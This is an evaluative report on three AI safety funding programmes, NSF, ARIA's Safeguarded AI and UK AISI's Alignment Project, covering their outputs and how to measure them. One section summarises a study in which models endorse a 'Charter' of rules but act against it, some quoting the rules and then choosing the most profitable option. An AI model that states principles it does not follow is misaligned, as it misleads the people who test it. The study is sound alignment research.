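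ARIA claims that fixed terms force its directors to cut projects that aren't working and put more into promising ones. It made this claim in an article that also invites people to apply to become directors. The public record of Safeguarded AI provides little support for the claim. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award before anyone had won it, so no researcher lost a grant. When ARIA gave up its industrial pilots, it let every existing applications project run to its scheduled end.

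By August 2026, ARIA listed seven of its 22 theory projects as closed and 15 as active. The closed projects may have finished as planned, since the first phase of theory was due to last about a year. ARIA was due to make its "go/no-go" decision on the platform teams in roughly the first half of 2026. In May, Ammann described the tooling area as fully funded, which suggests that ARIA did not use that decision to withdraw much money.

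Goldstein and Kearney's study of ARPA-E is the best source on how directors choose projects, but it does not show how well they decide which projects to stop. It compares finished projects that had high and low review scores. To judge decisions to stop, we would need to know what the stopped projects would have achieved, which is as hard to find out as what rejected proposals would have achieved.

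Suppose a funder has ten two-year projects, each costing £1m a year, and three of them will succeed. After a year, it stops the projects that look likely to fail and spends the money saved on new ones, which also have a 30% chance of success.

| Review after one year | Projects stopped | Successes lost | Successes from new projects | Total successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
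| Good: stops 80% of failures and 20% of successes | 6.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Poor: stops 60% of failures and 40% of successes | 5.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

The good review increases the number of successes by about a tenth. The poor review is worse than leaving every project alone, even though it still stops failures more often than successes. The new projects also finish a year later than the old ones would have, which matters if AI is improving quickly.

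Cybersecurity is a good subject for a funder that wants to stop projects early, because a red team either breaks into a system or doesn't. Dalrymple gave faster feedback as a reason for moving towards software. Bergemann and Morris's theory of incentives is much harder to review after a year. AISI's milestone reports can show whether a team has done the work it promised. But a team could meet every milestone while working on an idea that will fail on more capable systems, and a reviewer who tried to guess which ideas will fail might do no better than the poor review in the table.

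## What the funded research has produced so far

By October 2026, NSF's first grantees had had about three years to produce results and ARIA's theorists a little over two. The Alignment Project's teams had had less than a year, which is enough time for a quick set of experiments but hardly enough to develop a new theory. Under UK AISI's timetable, applicants were due to hear the decision in November 2025 and hold a first meeting within two weeks of signing a funding agreement, so most projects probably began around the start of 2026.

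The table shows the results of ten searches on arXiv, a website where mathematicians and computer scientists post papers. Each search was for papers that acknowledge one of the funds.

| Programme | Time since the first grants | Searches | Research papers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | About three years | 1 | 0 |
| Safeguarded AI | A little over two years | 6 | 3 |
| Alignment Project | Less than a year | 3 | 1 |

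These are minimum counts. The count for NSF is zero, but its eleven university teams, with about $1m each, have almost certainly published something in three years. Grantees normally thank NSF by award number, so a search for the programme's name would miss most of their papers. The searches also did not cover NSF's award records, which list the papers that grantees report.

### What NSF's grantees said about their own tools

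*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes a one-day meeting of more than 70 NSF grantees and other researchers in February 2025. The grantees gave talks and showed posters about their projects, but the report mostly covers what the participants thought researchers should do next.

The participants described the limits of existing methods. Testing gives no formal guarantee. Formal verification does, but it is hard to apply to large systems and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, such as whether an answer is misleading. A monitor can check a system while it runs, but often the right answer isn't available at that moment for comparison. The participants also complained that research on attacks against vision systems mostly considers small artificial changes to an image rather than conditions that real cameras encounter, such as rain and fog.

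This list doesn't show whether the grants have led to progress, because a workshop on future research naturally focuses on unsolved problems.

Most grantees came from control theory, formal methods or the study of machines run by software. The organisers therefore invited specialists in machine-learning theory and language models, fields they also considered critical to AI safety. According to the report, safety is less well defined for a chatbot than for a robot. This is consistent with the small number of chatbot projects among NSF's first awards.

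One of the participants' requests was for a language in which engineers could write different kinds of safety requirements, including absolute ones ("never hit the ceiling") and statistical ones ("fail less than once in 10,000 flights"). ARIA's theorists had been working on such a language since 2024, so the request is modest evidence that people outside ARIA's programme would use the result.

### Proofs that fit together

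The clearest result from ARIA's theorists is a method for combining safety proofs, presented in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026). A small electricity grid with ten devices, each with 1,000 possible states, has 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, combinations of states, far too many to check one by one. Checking each device separately means checking only 10,000 states, but a battery's safety depends on what the other devices do to it, so checking the battery alone proves little.

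Engineers have an established technique for this, called assume-guarantee reasoning. For each device they state an assumption about what it will receive and a guarantee about what it will send out. Let φ(s) mean that state s is safe, α(i) that input i meets the assumption, and γ(o) that output o meets the guarantee. If u gives the device's next state and v gives its output, the engineers have to prove two things:

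- φ(s) and α(i) together imply φ(u(s, i)), so a safe device with an acceptable input stays safe.
- φ(s) implies γ(v(s)), so a safe device always produces an acceptable output.

The engineers then check the connections between devices. If a power station's proof shows that it will send a battery at most 50 megawatts, and the battery's proof assumes it will receive at most 60, the proofs fit together. If the station's proof shows only that it will stay below 70, the engineers have no proof for the pair, even though each device has its own.

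Suppose the battery also sends the station a signal, forming a loop in which each device's proof relies on the other's guarantee. This isn't circular, because a device's output depends only on its current state. If both devices are safe now, both outputs are acceptable now, so both inputs are too, and both devices will be safe at the next step. The same argument applies to each step after that.

Capucci and Myers express all this in category theory, which lets them treat a device and the wiring between devices as the same kind of mathematical object. The same rules then cover machines that move in steps, machines that behave randomly, and systems that change continuously according to differential equations. They also prove that a certificate for a simplified model carries over to a more detailed one if the simplified model faithfully tracks the detailed one. An engineer could therefore prove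 something about a simple model of a battery and apply it to a realistic one.

For continuous systems, the certificates are Lyapunov functions, quantities that fall until the system settles, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If engineers can find one for a power grid, they know the grid will settle after a disturbance. Capucci and Myers use a version for systems with outside inputs, which guarantees that a limited disturbance can cause only a limited deviation. With their rules, engineers could combine certificates for parts of a grid into one for the whole.

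The result suits ARIA's plan well, because different specialists would model different parts of a real system. But Capucci and Myers leave practical implementations to future work, and somebody still has to find assumptions and guarantees that fit together. That search could be hard for a large grid, although ARIA wants to give this kind of work to AI systems.

ARIA wanted its theorists to coordinate and build on one another's work. The paper's two authors hold separate ARIA grants, and they thank Mirco Giacobbe and David Corfield, who lead two more of ARIA's listed theory projects, so the four evidently talked. They might have done so anyway, since the paper extends earlier work on combining systems and category theorists are a small community.

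ARIA's contribution is harder to isolate in the other two papers, *A Diagrammatic Basis for Computer Programming* (2025) and *Convex Biproducts, Stochastic Matrices and Tape Diagrams* (2026). Both acknowledge Italian and EU funding as well as ARIA's. *A Diagrammatic Basis* also thanks students at a 2022 school for discussions at an early stage of the project, about two years before Safeguarded AI began. ARIA's funding may have helped the researchers finish or improve that paper, but it can't have caused them to start the project.

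### The language and the toolkit

ARIA's theorists are expected to jointly produce a "dissertation-length" definition of the programme's modelling languages. In September 2026 ARIA still described this as the intended output. Its original schedule had the theorists delivering the full language that month, so the definition may be slightly late, or ARIA may have changed the date when it enlarged the toolkit. In its May thesis, ARIA also promised a library of results about combining models. Capucci and Myers's rules would fit naturally in that library, so the programme has produced at least part of what it promised.

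The open-source toolkit is also unfinished. ARIA said in October that it was still building and testing the toolkit, consistent with the original plan to complete the platform in August or September 2027.

Readers can get a sense of what such software might look like by trying CatColab, a collaborative modelling tool from the Topos Institute, where Myers works. ARIA's thesis lists it among works that underlie or extend the programme's ideas, so it is better seen as a related project than as an early release of the toolkit.

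Ammann compares the programme's most ambitious aim to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases. Companies began selling databases based on Codd's theory only at the end of the 1970s, so a good definition in 2026 might likewise have few users when the programme ends in 2027.

ARIA has closed seven of the individual theory projects, and 15 are active. A project's status is little guide to its success, since a closed project may simply have finished its work. The closed projects include Ohad Kammar's at Edinburgh, "Core representation underlying safeguarded AI", whose title is the closest to the shared language, and Vanessa Kosoy's on learning theory. The active ones include those led by Capucci, Myers and Giacobbe.

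ARIA's industrial teams have produced more practical research. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the chains, and identified where AI with guarantees might help. According to ARIA, the team is now working with industrial partners to build and test products. This is roughly what the first phase was for. The interviews could help later engineers avoid building products that drug companies don't want, but they don't show that a guaranteed controller can deliver medicines more reliably.

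### A test of a popular training method

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) is the paper found for the Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving also funded it. The paper is directly about alignment, and its result is mostly negative.

Companies first train a language model to predict an enormous amount of text. They then train it on examples of the behaviour they want, but examples can't cover every situation. *Alignment midtraining* adds a step between these two, training the model on many documents about the principles it should follow, in the hope that it will apply them in situations the examples leave out.

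To test this, Baines and colleagues invented a world in which a model decides which of five ships to send on a trading run. They gave some models documents about dispatchers who follow a "Charter" of rules, and others documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained each model on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same ship, so the model could not learn from the examples which motive was right. Finally, they gave the models cases where the motives conflict.

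In a second version of the experiment, they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured the opposite motive. These are the results for GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model they tested:

| What the model had read about | Follows that motive when every example fits both | Follows it after 2% of examples favour the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| The Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

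Training on the documents worked well until the examples contradicted them. Fewer than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of contrary examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. In a company's real training data, 2% of the examples could easily reward the wrong thing by accident.

In conversation, both versions of the Charter model could state the rules and endorsed them about equally often, but one version followed the Charter about seven times as often as the other. A company that checked its model by asking about its principles would have seen almost no difference between the two. This result strengthens the case for testing models' behaviour as well as their stated principles.

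Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would follow rules it had only read about, by leaving two of the Charter's seven rules out of the examples. Reading the Charter raised compliance with those two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in a smaller model, Gemma 27B. The gains shrank when the researchers also removed demonstrations of the two rules from the documents, leaving only descriptions. This is a serious problem for the method, whose main attraction is that it might teach behaviour nobody can demonstrate.

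The benefit of reading the Charter also depended on the training method. It fell from 34% to 8% when the researchers replaced the examples with reinforcement learning on another model. Some models that reasoned in writing quoted the Charter and then chose the most profitable ship anyway.

The experiments may understate what companies can achieve, because Baines and colleagues used a short version of the usual training and say their methods may not match those of the leading companies. The world of ships and charters is also simple and artificial, though this has the advantage that no model could have learned its rules earlier from the internet. A company could settle whether its own methods do better by running the same test on its models and publishing the result.

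This is a good example of research that independent teams should do, since a company that relies on midtraining has less reason to publicise the method's weaknesses. It is weaker evidence that AISI's call needed to be broad. Five of the six authors work at Arcadia Impact and the other at Resolution, and the study is conventional machine-learning research that a focused programme on training methods could have funded just as easily. Economists and physicists whom only a broad call would have reached will need more time to produce results.

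### How a count of papers would rank the funds

Suppose all three funds were equally good. Each project publishes nothing in its first year and one paper in every year after that. If we round the projects' ages in October 2026 to three years, two years and one year, the totals would be:

| | October 2026 | October 2027 | October 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's first 11 projects | 22 | 33 | 44 |
| ARIA's 22 theory projects | 22 | 44 | 66 |
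| The Alignment Project's 60 projects | 0 | 60 | 120 |

A count of papers today would mostly reflect when each funder started. By that measure, the Alignment Project would go from last place to first in a year without any change in the quality of its research.

Dividing by cost adds a second distortion. By October 2028 ARIA would have paid about £82,000 per theory paper, assuming it spent the full £5.4m ceiling for the two phases. NSF would have paid about £185,000 and the Alignment Project £225,000. The example assumes every project has the same output at the same age, so ARIA would look nearly three times as efficient as the Alignment Project only because its theory grants were smaller and started earlier. In practice, projects with more money publish more, but Fortin and Currie's results suggest the increase is less than proportional, so a real count would probably still make small grants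 look more efficient than they are.

Counting papers is also an imprecise measure because their usefulness varies. Capucci and Myers's rules could save years of work or be of little practical use, depending on whether ARIA finishes its toolkit. Baines and colleagues' result is useful now but could become outdated once companies change how they train models.

### Better measures

The most direct measure is whether AI developers use the research. A developer might change how it trains models because of Baines and colleagues' results, for example, or use ARIA's toolkit to check code that an AI system has written. Research would be fairly unlikely to pass this test by accident, but the test favours experiments over theory. Developers might also use the toolkit mainly to make their models better at mathematics, which would be a success for ARIA but would help alignment only indirectly. For most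 of NSF's projects, the relevant users would be companies that make robots and vehicles.

ARIA defines success as producing verified systems that real users can compare with what they have now, a toolkit that others build on, and a change in what people in AI safety and engineering believe is achievable. An evaluator could check the verified systems before the programme ends. The other aims are harder to check, particularly because ARIA expects the most important applications to come from other people after 2027. That may well be true of good infrastructure, but it also means that evaluators could take years to recognise a disappointing toolkit.

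Funders could also count the researchers they have brought into the field. They should wait until a few years after the grants end, because an economist who takes one grant and returns to studying auctions adds less than a doctoral student who spends the next ten years on alignment. NSF has an advantage here because its longer grants can cover much of a doctorate. The workshop also suggests a less drastic change, in which robotics experts start working on language models without changing employers.

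Follow-on funding is easy to observe but harder to interpret. If Coefficient Giving supports a team that the AI Security Institute (AISI) funded first, it might be confirming AISI's judgement or might just share its tastes. Funding from a company that wants to use the results would be stronger evidence. AISI also doesn't expect to run a similar programme this year, so its teams would do worse on this measure because of a decision they had no part in.

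A government most needs to know how much of the research would have happened without its money, and the papers contain a few hints. Coefficient Giving might have paid for all of Baines and colleagues' study if AISI had turned it down. ARIA's money probably made more difference to Capucci, whom ARIA lists as an independent researcher, since he may have had no university salary.

AISI, like NSF, could get better evidence of its grants' effects by following applicants who narrowly missed one. AISI turned down 41 shortlisted teams. In two years, it could ask the 20 that came closest to winning what they did instead, and compare them with the 20 that won most narrowly.

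Even this comparison would be imprecise. With 20 teams in each group and about half of them succeeding, chance alone could produce a gap of around 30 percentage points. AISI could tell if the grants had made a very large difference or almost none, but could detect little in between. Still, the comparison would only require sending some emails, and AISI would learn more from it than from a list of winners' papers.

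### Who could judge the results

The researchers' papers and the funders' websites are not independent evaluations, nor is the NSF workshop report, which came from the grantees and their guests. The arXiv searches did not cover audits, parliamentary inquiries or commissioned reviews, so independent evaluations of the three programmes may exist.

The type of evaluation matters as much as its independence. An auditor can check whether ARIA spent its money properly, but would not normally judge whether its theorists chose the right mathematics. That takes a specialist, and many of the people who know enough categorical systems theory hold ARIA grants or work with someone who does. The National Academies' review of ARPA-E is a better model than an audit because it examined how the agency worked as well as where its money went.

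An evaluator could avoid much of this problem by testing the toolkit in practice. Power engineers with no connection to ARIA could try to model part of a real grid, state what "safe" means for it, and see whether the software finds and checks a proof. They could judge whether it worked, and whether their existing tools would have been better, without knowing any category theory.
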